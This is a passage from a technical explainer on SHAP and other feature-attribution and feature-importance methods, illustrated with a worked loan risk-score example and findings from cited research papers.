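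With three features, the other six subsets each have a weight of 1/3, and the regression can be done by hand. The three coefficients must add up to 50, so the six squared errors can be grouped into three pairs, one for each feature. Income alone raises the reference score by 10, and removing income from the full set lowers the score by 30, so its coefficient a must minimize (a − 10)² + (a − 30)², which gives a = 20. For debt, the two targets are 15 and 35, which gives 25, and for job history both are 5, which gives 5. These coefficients add up to 50, so they solve the whole regression. LIME with unlimited width gave the same coefficients, but its fitted model predicts 65 for the applicant instead of 70, because the fit isn't required to match the applicant's score. With interactions among three or more features, the coefficients would generally differ too.

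LIME gives most weight to copies close to the case, whereas KernelSHAP gives equally high weight to nearly full and nearly empty subsets. With ten features, a subset of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Van Batenburg gives a complete proof that KernelSHAP's regression produces the Shapley values, filling gaps in the original proof.

The proof assumes that the regression includes every subset. According to the documentation of SHAP's kernel explainer, the default number of samples is 2,048 plus two for each feature. That covers every subset for up to 11 features, but only about 0.2% of them for 20. Since version 0.47.0, the explainer also selects the top ten features by default and fits only those. In a model with 40 features, at least 30 will then get a value of zero, which may mean only that they weren't selected. The reported values still add up to the full gap, so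 the selected features receive whatever the others would have received. Users who rely on the dummy property or on symmetry should turn this selection off.

No sampling method is best in every case. Chen compared several on tree ensembles for three datasets, where the estimates could be checked against exact values. KernelSHAP with paired subsets converged fastest with 10 and 79 features. With 280, adaptive methods converged fastest. They sampled each feature separately and used more runs for features whose added value varied a lot. Chen suspected that many of the 280 features hardly mattered, and tested this by adding 100 irrelevant features to the smallest dataset. The adaptive methods were again the least affected.

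### TreeSHAP

For tree models, TreeSHAP avoids sampling subsets. Two small trees, added together, can reproduce the risk score. One tests income and then debt, and returns 20, 30, 35 or 65. The other tests job history and returns 0 or 5. Because Shapley values are linear, TreeSHAP can compute them for each tree separately and add the results.

When the reference is the person with no marks, an input reaches the first tree's "low income only" leaf if it has the applicant's income and the reference person's debt. This happens only if income switches before debt. Switching income then adds the leaf's 30 points, and switching debt removes them. Income switches first in half of the orders, so the leaf contributes +15 to income and −15 to debt. The other leaves' contributions are calculated the same way.

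| Leaf | Score at leaf | Credit to low income | Credit to high debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| Low income only | 30 | +15 | −15 |
| High debt only | 35 | −17.5 | +17.5 |
| Both | 65 | +32.5 | +32.5 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **25** |

The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves instead of the number of feature subsets. A tree with a depth of at most six has no more than 64 leaves, even if the data have hundreds of features. TreeSHAP's interventional mode repeats the calculation for each case in the background data and averages the results. Chen describes the result as exact for the version of SHAP that fills in missing features regardless of the values of the known ones.

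The path-dependent mode needs no background data. When it reaches a test on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went down each. This is meant to approximate filling in missing features with values that fit the known ones, but the result depends on how the tree is arranged.

Suppose the training cases match the lender's population. In the tree that tests income first, if only income is known, the algorithm follows the low-income branch, where 80% of cases have high debt, so the expected score is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 30 = 58. If only debt is known, the algorithm weights the two income branches equally and gets 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 35 = 50, even though 80% of people with high debt have a low income. A tree that tests debt first gives everyone the same scores, but the algorithm now weights the branches equally when only income is known, which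 gives 47.5, and follows the high-debt branch when only debt is known, which gives 59. The resulting SHAP values for the refused applicant follow.

| First test in the tree | Low income | High debt | Short job history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16.25 | 8.25 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Debt | 6.5 | 18 | 3 | 27.5 |

The main reason for the refusal changes from income to debt, although the two trees give the same output for every possible applicant. The interventional mode gives the same attributions for both trees because it depends only on their outputs.

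According to its documentation, SHAP's tree explainer defaults to "auto", which uses the interventional mode if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list the change to this setting under version 0.47.0, from March 2025. Leaving out the optional background data can therefore change the attributions with no other sign that anything is different. A lender who uses TreeSHAP to find reasons for refusals should record the mode along with the attributions.

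### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

The risk score has only one output, but a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome usually has several. Many of these models add up log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Even odds have a log-odds of 0, and adding about 0.69 doubles the odds. The model then converts the total to a probability, which the lender may compare with a threshold to make a decision. Neither step reverses the order of any two applicants, but the choice of which output to explain can still change the attributions.

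The scale matters because SHAP compares the case with an average, and an average taken on one scale does not generally convert to the average on the other. Suppose a model uses a single feature, the number of late payments. A third of applicants have a predicted default probability of 0.1%, a third 10% and a third 50%. With only one feature, there are no interactions or correlations, so SHAP assigns it the whole gap between the prediction and the average.

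For an applicant in the middle group, the log-odds are −2.20 and the population average is −3.03, so the feature's SHAP value is +0.84. On the probability scale, the applicant's probability is 10% and the average is 20%, so the SHAP value is −10 percentage points. The same record of late payments raises the applicant's risk on one scale and lowers it on the other. The signs differ because very safe applicants greatly lower the average log-odds but barely affect the average probability, which mostly reflects the risky third.

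The two answers can disagree even when both are reported in log-odds. With its "logit" option, SHAP's kernel explainer averages the probabilities and then converts the average to log-odds. The average of 20% becomes −1.38, so the middle applicant's SHAP value is −0.81 instead of +0.84.

Rankings can change as well. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, analyse models with two independent, normally distributed features. For example, a model of this kind might have feature effects on the log-odds that both average zero, with standard deviations of 2 for the first feature and 1 for the second. Suppose the first feature contributes 1.0 to the log-odds in a particular case and the second contributes 1.1. These are also the SHAP values in log-odds, so the second feature ranks higher. In probabilities, the first feature ranks higher, with a SHAP value of about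 21 percentage points against about 18 for the second. This is because learning the first feature's value removes more of the uncertainty about the total, which moves the average probability further from 50%. Uncertainty doesn't affect the SHAP values in log-odds, because the average of a sum depends only on the averages of its parts.

Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases with the same spreads and an average log-odds of 1. A feature's sign differed between log-odds and probabilities in 10.7% of cases, and the most important feature differed in 5.5%. Between log-odds and the accept-or-reject decision, the sign differed in 23.9% of cases and the most important feature in 10.8%. The differences between log-odds and probabilities almost vanished when the log-odds varied very little from case to case, because the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities is nearly straight over a short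 range.

The default scale of SHAP values depends on the model. According to the documentation of SHAP's tree explainer, the default "raw" output is log-odds for a yes-or-no classifier built with XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles, but probabilities for a random forest from the scikit-learn library. The two models' default SHAP values are therefore in different units. The tree explainer can convert to probabilities, but only in interventional mode.

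Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output that the organisation uses, so a bank estimating losses would explain probabilities and a bank refusing a loan would explain the decision. Explaining the decision fits the question a refused applicant asks, but the decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and the SHAP values jump with it, so two nearly identical applicants on either side can get very different explanations. Explaining the probability avoids the jump, but it explains the applicant's estimated risk, which is slightly different from explaining why the application failed.

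## Global importance rankings and how they differ from explanations of one case

A SHAP value applies to one applicant's score, while measures of global importance describe the whole population. Some global measures show how much less accurate the model's predictions become without a feature, which requires true outcomes such as repayment records. Others show how far the feature moves the score, which requires only the model and a sample of cases.

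To compare them, suppose the lender's score gains a fourth feature, B, which is 1 for an applicant with a past bankruptcy:

f = 20 + 10L + 15D + 5J + 20LD + 40B

One percent of applicants have the flag, independently of their other features, so the average score rises from 42.5 to 42.9. Suppose also that the lender once lent to everyone who applied and recorded what each loan cost it, in dollars per $1,000 lent. For every combination of features, the average cost turned out to equal the score. Individual loans still cost more or less than predicted, but no other formula using these four features would have a smaller average squared error. (Real lenders see repayment only for the people they accept, so they usually can't measure accuracy on the people they refuse.)

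### Measures of accuracy

Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced with random forests, shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much the model's error grows:

PI_j = E[ℓ(Y, f(X̃_j, X₋ⱼ))] − E[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

Here E is the average over the population, Y is the true outcome, ℓ is the error (squared error in this example), X̃_j is the shuffled feature and X₋ⱼ is all the other features. Shuffling job history changes its value for 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of applicants and moves each of their scores by 5 points, so the average squared error rises by 25 × 0.48 = 12. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses the ratio of the two errors instead of the difference and calls it model reliance. A ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference. When features are correlated, shuffling also creates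 unrealistic inputs, and the model's errors on those inputs count towards the result.

Another approach is to drop the feature, train a new model without it and compare the errors. Researchers call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

LOCO_j = E[ℓ(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

where f₋ⱼ is the model trained without feature j. Without job history, the best the lender can do is add the average of 2 points to everyone's score. This is 3 points too low for 40% of applicants and 2 points too high for the rest, so the squared error rises by 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6. That is half the permutation importance, because shuffling gives the model wrong values, while the retrained model only has to manage without them. As Fisher and colleagues point out, LOCO compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either of them relies on the feature. It describes what the training procedure can achieve without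 it.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the Shapley value to accuracy. Their method, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), uses the value function

v(S) = E[ℓ(Y, f_∅)] − E[ℓ(Y, f_S(X_S))]

where f_S is the model's average output among cases that match the known features, and f_∅ is its average over everyone. The value of a group of features is therefore the reduction in error it allows, compared with giving every applicant the average score. In the example, income alone reduces the squared error by 306.25, debt alone by 342.25 and the two together by 422.25. Income adds 306.25 if it comes before debt and 80 if it comes after, so its SAGE value is the average, 193.1.

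| Measure (squared error) | High debt | Low income | Short job history | Bankruptcy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 362.5 | 250 | 12 | 31.7 | 656.2 |
| Drop and retrain (LOCO) | 116 | 80 | 6 | 15.8 | 217.8 |
| SAGE | 229.1 | 193.1 | 6 | 15.8 | 444.1 |

Only the SAGE values add up to 444.1, the amount by which all four features together reduce the error. The LOCO values add up to less than half of that because income and debt are correlated, so a model that loses one can recover some of the information from the other. Covert and colleagues note that two perfectly correlated features would both look unimportant under LOCO, however useful they were as a pair.

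They also tested how well each measure predicts the accuracy of models trained on only some of the features. They retrained a model on each of thousands of feature subsets and correlated its performance with the subset's total importance. On German credit data, the correlation was 0.26 for LOCO and 0.96 for both SAGE and permutation importance. On images of handwritten digits, where removing a single pixel hardly affects a retrained model, it was −0.45 for LOCO and 0.49 for the other two. SAGE was clearly better than LOCO in these tests but barely differed from permutation importance, which is simpler to compute.

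### A redundant feature with a high score

An example in *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) shows how far these measures can disagree. Three features form a chain that leads to the outcome Y. X₁ is a random number, X₂ is X₁ plus random noise, X₃ is X₂ plus more noise, and Y is X₃ plus still more. X₁ and the noise at each step all have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. X₁ and X₂ affect Y only through X₃, so they add no information about Y once X₃ is known.

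The variance of Y is 4. A model can explain 1 unit of it using X₁ alone, 2 using X₂ alone, and 3 using X₃ alone. A model using several of these features explains only as much as the best of them does alone. X₂ therefore adds 2 if it comes first, 1 if it comes after X₁ alone, and 0 if X₃ is already included. Over the six possible orders, it adds 1, 0, 2, 2, 0 and 0, an average of 5/6.

| Measure | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
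|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the feature alone | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shapley value of variance explained | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Drop and retrain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Permutation importance in the best model, f = X₃ | 0 | 0 | 6 |

X₂ scores 2, 0.83 or 0 depending on the measure, and all three scores are correct. If X₃ is expensive to record, X₂ is the best substitute, as the first row shows. If the data already include X₃, recording X₂ as well is a waste, as the third row shows. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) explains more generally that no single score can show both whether a feature is associated with the outcome on its own and whether it is still associated once the others are known. In its opening example, permutation importance and LOCO differ in how they rank the most important features of a random forest that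 predicts daily bicycle rentals from twelve features and explains 90% of the variance.

A high Shapley value is therefore a poor reason to keep a feature. Sarpong and Commey warn that choosing features is a separate modelling decision that the Shapley axioms don't settle. Zheng and Raskutti propose replacing the average over orders with the minimum, which gives 0, 0 and 1 in the chain and so picks out X₃. Their method assumes that a feature that adds nothing to some group of features also adds nothing to any larger group. This assumption fails for some interactions. If the outcome is whether exactly one of two coins lands heads, each coin alone is useless, so the minimum is zero for both, even though a prediction needs both.

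The method of filling in missing values also affects global importance scores. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with missing values that fit the known ones, but their sampling algorithm ignores the known values and draws the missing ones from the whole population. For the model f = X₃, the algorithm would give X₂ a score of zero instead of 0.83, because the model never uses X₂.

### Mean absolute SHAP

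The global ranking that most users of SHAP see doesn't measure accuracy at all. It averages the sizes of a feature's SHAP values over a sample of n cases, ignoring their signs:

Φ_j = (1/n) Σᵢ |φ_j(x⁽ⁱ⁾)|

Ignoring the signs is necessary because positive and negative values cancel: in the lender's population, every feature's SHAP values average exactly zero. The practice is common in current research. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), for example, ranks molecular and compositional features this way for three models and then combines the rankings.

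Mean absolute SHAP is calculated without outcomes, so a feature can rank high even if it makes the predictions worse. Suppose job history turned out to be unrelated to the cost of a loan. Its mean absolute SHAP value would stay the same, because the scores would be the same. Its permutation importance would fall from 12 to 0, because shuffling the column would not make the scores less accurate. Its SAGE value would be −6, because the score would be more accurate with a constant 2 points in place of the job history term. A validator can use mean absolute SHAP to find which features affect the scores most, but needs outcomes to find which ones make the scores more accurate.

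For the lender, the marginal version of SHAP, which fills in missing features from the whole population regardless of the known ones, gives these values:

| Income and debt | Share of applicants | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither low income nor high debt | 40% | −9 | −11.5 |
| Low income only | 10% | 6 | −16.5 |
| High debt only | 10% | −14 | 8.5 |
| Low income and high debt | 40% | 11 | 13.5 |

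Income's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.4 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 14 + 0.4 × 11 = 10.0. The same calculation gives 12.5 for debt. Job history's SHAP values are still 3 and −2, so its mean absolute value is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4.

### The bankruptcy flag

The flag doesn't interact with the other features and is independent of them, so its SHAP value is 40 × (B − 0.01). This is 39.6 for a bankrupt applicant and −0.4 for anyone else. The mean absolute value is 0.01 × 39.6 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.79, so the flag ranks last, behind job history and far behind debt.

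A bankrupt applicant with a good income, little debt and a long job history scores 60, which is 17.1 points above average. The bankruptcy flag contributes 39.6 points, and the other features contribute −9, −11.5 and −2. Without the flag, this person would score 20, the lowest possible score. If the lender refuses the application, bankruptcy is the only feature in the formula that can explain the refusal. A refusal letter based on the global ranking would name high debt and low income, neither of which this applicant has.

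Both results are right because they describe different groups. The 39.6 is the flag's contribution for someone who has it, while the 0.79 is its mean absolute contribution across the whole population, 99% of whom get only −0.4 from it. A feature's mean absolute value depends on both the size of its effect and how often the effect occurs. For an independent yes-or-no feature worth w points and held by a share p of applicants, that mean is 2wp(1 − p). To match debt's 12.5, the flag would have to be worth about 630 points if 1% of applicants had it, or apply to about 19% of applicants if it were worth 40 points.

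The accuracy measures rank bankruptcy above job history, at 15.8 to 6 for both LOCO and SAGE. This reverses the order given by mean absolute SHAP values because of squaring, not because the flag matters more for accuracy than for output. Shuffling the bankruptcy column changes the score by 40 points for 1.98% of applicants, an average absolute change of 0.79. For job history, the average absolute change is 5 × 0.48 = 2.4. Both averages equal the mean absolute SHAP values. Squaring the changes before averaging gives rare, large effects more weight, so the order of a global ranking can depend on whether the method uses absolute or squared amounts.

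*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) found the same pattern in a mortality model trained on 14,407 people. Many medical measurements had low global importance but were extremely important for a few individuals. These rare, large effects, such as those of abnormal test results, always raised the predicted risk, and no result could lower it by as much.

### What averaging hides

A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values shows neither the direction of an effect nor how it varies between people. Income's bar is 10 long, but its SHAP values for individual applicants range from −14 to 11. The chart can't show that low income raises the score and higher income lowers it, which may be the first thing a validator wants to check. It also can't show that the effect of low income depends on debt, adding 11 points for applicants with high debt and 6 for those without.

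Plotting every case restores much of this information. SHAP's summary plots show the direction and spread of each feature's effects by drawing one dot per case, coloured by the feature's value. Dependence plots set a single feature's value against its SHAP value. In the mortality model from *Explainable AI for Trees*, a systolic blood pressure of 180 contributed quite different amounts to different people's predictions, because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people. Such plots have existed for years, but *φ-Table* (2025) observes that global SHAP results are still usually reported as a ranking by size that omits direction, uncertainty and stability.

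Averaging attributions over smaller groups can also reveal problems that a single overall average hides. *Explainable AI for Trees* applied SHAP to the error of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take, and plotted each feature's contribution to the error over time. As a test, the researchers swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the contribution of the room feature changed sharply when it began. Using the same plots, they also found a temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed. SAGE values average these error attributions over the whole population, so the overall SAGE ranking would have obscured when each problem started.

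Other summaries of the same SHAP values can produce very different rankings. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, in *Summarize with Caution*, compared the mean absolute value with three alternatives. The range is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values. The typical range is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which leaves out the extremes. The frequency in the top three is the share of cases for which the feature has one of the three largest SHAP values, ignoring signs. All four are easy to calculate for the lender:

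| Summary | High debt | Low income | Short job history | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 12.5 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 0.79 |
| Range | 30 | 25 | 5 | 40 |
| Typical range | 30 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Frequency in the top three | 100% | 100% | 99% | 1% |

The bankruptcy flag ranks first by range and last by every other measure. A validator who sees both its range and its typical range can tell that it has a large effect on a small group, which neither number shows alone.

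Okeson and colleagues found similar differences in real data. In a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean absolute value, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34% of people.

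The researchers then interviewed seven developers, first showing them the standard SHAP ranking and later all four. The seven came from an earlier group of ten, all of whom used the standard ranking at work. The extra rankings made the developers less sure that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped. Five of the seven said they would investigate features whose rank changed between summaries. One investigated diastolic blood pressure and noticed patients with readings below 20, which were probably missing or mistyped values. Several worried about how long this would take. With only seven participants, who all saw the rankings in a fixed order, the study can't establish how much the extra summaries improve decisions, but it does give examples of problems the summaries helped to find.

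### From the ranking to one case

The bankrupt applicant shows that a global ranking can fail badly for one person. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested such rankings on single cases in the language model GPT-2 Small. Their features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as thousands of features, most of them inactive for any given text. They used SHAP to explain a sentiment classifier built on these features. Then, for each of 100 sentences, they switched features off one at a time and measured how much the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

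With a linear classifier, the sizes of the measured effects had an average rank correlation of 0.41 with the sizes of a sentence's own SHAP values and −0.27 with the global averages. Most of this gap arose because features with high global averages were often inactive in the sentence, so switching them off did nothing. Among active features alone, the correlations were 0.20 for the local values and 0.29 for the global ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With a neural network as the classifier, the global averages correlated significantly better with the sizes of the effects, at 0.37 against 0.08 for the local values.

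The local values still predicted direction better. Among active features, their correlation with the signed effects was 0.14 for the linear classifier, against −0.31 for the global averages. Global averages therefore failed on single sentences mainly because they included absent features and got the direction wrong. But all of these correlations are low, so the local explanations also predicted the effects poorly. One reason may be that SHAP explained the classifier, while the effects came from the language model.

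### From one case to the model

An explanation of a single prediction can prove that a model uses a feature. Marginal SHAP always assigns zero to a feature the model never uses, so an exactly calculated nonzero value means that the model's output depends on the feature somewhere. For example, the bankruptcy flag contributes −0.4 even when the applicant is not bankrupt, which shows that the model uses it.

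An explanation of one case can't show how much a feature matters in other cases. Someone who saw only the bankrupt applicant's explanation would think bankruptcy dominates the model, while someone who saw only the refused applicant's would think it hardly counts. Looking at more cases helps slowly when an effect is rare. A developer who reads 50 randomly chosen explanations has a 61% chance of seeing no bankrupt applicant, and needs to read about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Picking out the cases with extreme SHAP values is much quicker than reading a random sample, provided someone has computed the values for the whole population.

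A SHAP value of zero is less informative than a non-zero one, even if it holds for every case in the data. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model with two features and data that lie on a ring. The output clearly varies with the first feature around the ring, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on it. This is possible because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of feature values that lie off the ring, and the researchers chose the outputs there to cancel the feature's effect.

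Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data independently before computing and averaging the SHAP values, so that the average also covers combinations that don't occur in the data. They prove that a small average then does justify dropping the feature, even with KernelSHAP's estimates. They had to design their counterexample deliberately, and it doesn't show how often ordinary models behave this way.

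Developers can also check whether features are needed by removing them and testing the new model. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used SHAP values from a complex model to simplify a standard statistical model of fall risk, with records from 220,341 patients in Scotland. Their method identified 304 of the 409 features to drop and a few nonlinear terms and interactions to add. The new model had 129 parameters instead of 423, and it scored 0.722 on the C-index, compared with 0.713 for the original. The C-index measures how often a model gives the higher risk to the patient who falls sooner. This result supports the changes as a whole, but it doesn't show that each dropped feature was irrelevant.

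### How well methods recover importance

On real data, nobody knows the true importance of a feature, so researchers test the methods on simulated data. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen did this in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026) for two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. These are neural networks pretrained on many tables that can predict outcomes in a new table from labelled examples, without further training. The study compared them with three kinds of boosted tree ensemble, including XGBoost, and with the elastic net, a regularised linear regression. The 48 scenarios had 10 or 50 features, 200 or 1,000 training cases and varying amounts of correlation.

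The study compared each method's scores with the quantity that method is meant to estimate, which was a feature's value alone, its added value once all the others are known, or its Shapley value. This avoids treating differences in what the methods measure as errors. For example, a feature that is only correlated with a cause of the outcome should score zero under LOCO but can correctly have a positive SAGE value.

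The foundation models did best at measuring what each feature can predict alone. When the outcome depended on the features in nonlinear ways, they identified 91% to 94% of the relevant features, compared with 77% to 85% for the boosted trees. Part of this gap may arise because the trees used settings chosen for the full set of features even when they had only one. For added value, measured by LOCO, the foundation models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 to 0.82 with the true ranking in the nonlinear scenarios, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for the trees. For Shapley importance, measured by SAGE, the two differed little, with correlations of about 0.8.

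Scenarios in which the outcome depended only on products of features were harder, and LOCO rankings from the foundation models had correlations of 0.73 to 0.75 with the truth. With 50 features, 1,000 cases and a correlation of 0.9 within pairs of features, TabPFN-3 found 67% of the relevant features and TabICLv2 found 57%, while the trees averaged 75%. Measuring each feature's predictive value on its own does not help in these scenarios, because that value is zero for every feature by design.

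The quality of the underlying model limits all of these estimates. The elastic net can't represent interactions, and in the scenarios that contained only interactions, its LOCO scores identified only 37% of the features that mattered. For LOCO and SAGE, *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) recommends averaging several models and measuring importance on the averaged model, instead of averaging the importance scores of separate models, because a more accurate model directly reduces the error in both measures.

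Real data would probably be harder than these simulations. All the features were normally distributed, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen gave each method the number of relevant features to select. They tested SAGE only with ten features and filled in missing features from the true distribution, which an analyst would normally have to estimate.

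## What it means to leave a feature out

Most models cannot run with features missing, so the value function v(S) must define the model's output when only the features in a set S are known. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which can give different attributions for the same model and case.

### Four value functions

Let x_S be the values of the features in S for the case being explained, and let R be the remaining features. The last column of the table shows v(S) for the refused applicant when only the low income is known, using the original risk score without the bankruptcy flag.

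| Value function | Formula for v(S) | Value when only low income is known |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | f_S(x_S), where f_S is a new model trained on the features in S | 60 |
| Reference case x′ | f(x_S, x′_R) | 30 |
| Marginal version | E[f(x_S, X_R)] | 49.5 |
| Conditional version | E[f(x_S, X_R) given X_S = x_S] | 60 |

Retraining discards the features in R and fits a new model to the rest. The figure of 60 depends on the assumption, as in the loan-cost example, that the average cost of past loans equals the score for every combination of features. The best prediction from income alone is then the average score of low-income applicants. This approach needs a separate model for every subset of features, and it explains the combined behavior of all those models, although only one of them was used to refuse the applicant.

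The reference-case version fills in the missing values from one person. If that person has none of the three marks, the result is 20 + 10 = 30.

The marginal version keeps the applicant's low income and takes debt and job history from each member of the population in turn. Half of these composite applicants have high debt, so the average score is 20 + 10 + 7.5 + 2 + 10 = 49.5. The missing values all come from the same person, which preserves any correlation among them. Some methods draw each missing feature separately, which lowers even the starting average from 42.5 to 39.5, because only 25% of the composite applicants then have both low income and high debt.

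The conditional version fills in missing values only from people who share the known values. Among low-income applicants, 80% have high debt, so the average is 20 + 10 + 12 + 2 + 16 = 60.

Retraining and the conditional version both give 60 because, if a model predicts as well as possible, its average output among people with a low income is also the best prediction from low income alone. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, using survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features, then trained another forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features. The Shapley values for the retrained forests' accuracy agreed with the global values that the conditional version gave for the original forest.

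If the features are independent, those in R have the same distribution among people who match the case on S as among everyone. The marginal and conditional averages are then equal for every S, and so are the Shapley values. Short job history, which is independent of income and debt and does not interact with them, gets 3 points either way. When features are correlated, the two versions generally differ.

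The name SHAP is used for both the conditional and marginal versions. Lundberg and Lee defined it with the conditional version, but their KernelSHAP algorithm computes the marginal one, which they justified as an approximation for independent features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists several methods whose definition and computation differ in this way. TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode, whose results changed when the tree was rearranged, fits neither definition exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi report an email from Scott Lundberg explaining that this mode assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

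### The gap in the uniqueness argument

People often defend SHAP as the only fair way to attribute a prediction. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A fair attribution has completeness, symmetry, the dummy property and linearity.
2. The Shapley value is the only division of a game that has all four properties.
3. SHAP represents the prediction as a game and computes that game's Shapley value.
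4. Therefore SHAP is the only fair attribution of the prediction.

Step 2 is Shapley's theorem, and step 1 is a matter of judgement. Even if we accept both, step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because more than one game can represent the same prediction. The axioms determine how to divide the amounts v(S), but not what those amounts should be. When only low income is known, v could be 30, 49.5 or 60, and each choice gives attributions that satisfy all four axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a reason to prefer one of these methods.

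The axioms can also mislead because they describe the value function v, while users care about the model f. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes v. With some value functions, though, a feature that never changes f can still change v, so it can get a nonzero attribution when users want zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi repair this by stating the properties in terms of the model. They prove that the reference-case version is the only method with a certain list of such properties. Their theorem closes the gap once someone has chosen a reference case, but it doesn't determine which one to choose.

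Averaging over many reference cases gives the marginal version. This keeps the dummy property and linearity, but not always symmetry between features of the model. Suppose a score is 10A + 10B, where A and B are independent, 10% of people have A and 90% have B. For someone with both, A gets 9 points and B gets 1, although the formula treats them identically. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, see nothing wrong with such a result. The attributions explain how far a person's score is from the average, and a rare value contributes more to that distance than a common one.

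### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Janzing and colleagues use an example with two bits to show how the conditional version can credit an irrelevant feature. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the population the two bits are always equal, with half the cases (0, 0) and half (1, 1). For the case (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

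| Known features | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. The marginal version holds x₂ at 1 and draws x₁ from the whole population, so the average output stays at 0.5. The conditional version averages only over cases where x₂ is 1. In all of them x₁ is also 1, so the average is 1.

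Under the conditional version, x₂ therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after x₁, so its Shapley value is 0.25, the same as x₁'s. In general, each bit gets x₁/2 − 1/4, which is −0.25 for the case (0, 0). Under the marginal version, x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets the whole 0.5. The conditional version breaks no Shapley axiom here, because x₂ changes v even though it doesn't change f.

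Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a medical example. They trained a linear model on data from 442 patients to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features. The fitted model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional version credited the other seven features anyway, while the reference-case version gave them zero.

Part of that credit may come from how Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional averages. They used only patients in the training data who matched the case on the known features, and few patients share an exact blood measurement. If no other patient shares any of a case's values, learning any one feature identifies the patient, and all ten features get equal credit. They also tried looser matching, which changed the attributions, but they had no clear rule for how loose it should be. Better estimation would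 not remove the credit altogether, because it also appears in the two-bit example, where the distribution is known exactly.

Whether this credit is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a fairness audit of a model that must not use a certain feature and does not use it. The conditional version could lead the auditor to think that it does. Chen and colleagues see a possible use for the same behaviour. They trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, and left out body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation anyway, the conditional version gave it credit because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. In the same way, credit for an excluded sensitive feature could alert an auditor that other features are standing in for it. (A simple check of the correlations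 could do that too, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.)

Adding body mass index to the list also reduced the importance of the features the model did use, even though the model and the people were the same. Kumar and colleagues object to this dependence on which features are listed, because it is often unclear whether two closely related measurements should count as one feature or two.

### The causal case for the marginal version

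Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the correct definition, and that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to treat it as an approximation. The argument relies on a distinction between seeing and setting. If we see that an applicant has a low income, we also learn that high debt is likely. If we set the income entry on an application form to "low", we learn nothing about the debt. Judea Pearl's do-operator, a standard notation in the study of causes, marks the second kind of change:

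E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The right-hand side is the marginal version. The equation holds because the intervention changes only the numbers that go into the model. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an applicant's real income from the income value given to the model. Real income and real debt may affect each other, or something else may affect both, but changing one input value does not change another. The only causal fact required is that the model's inputs determine its output.

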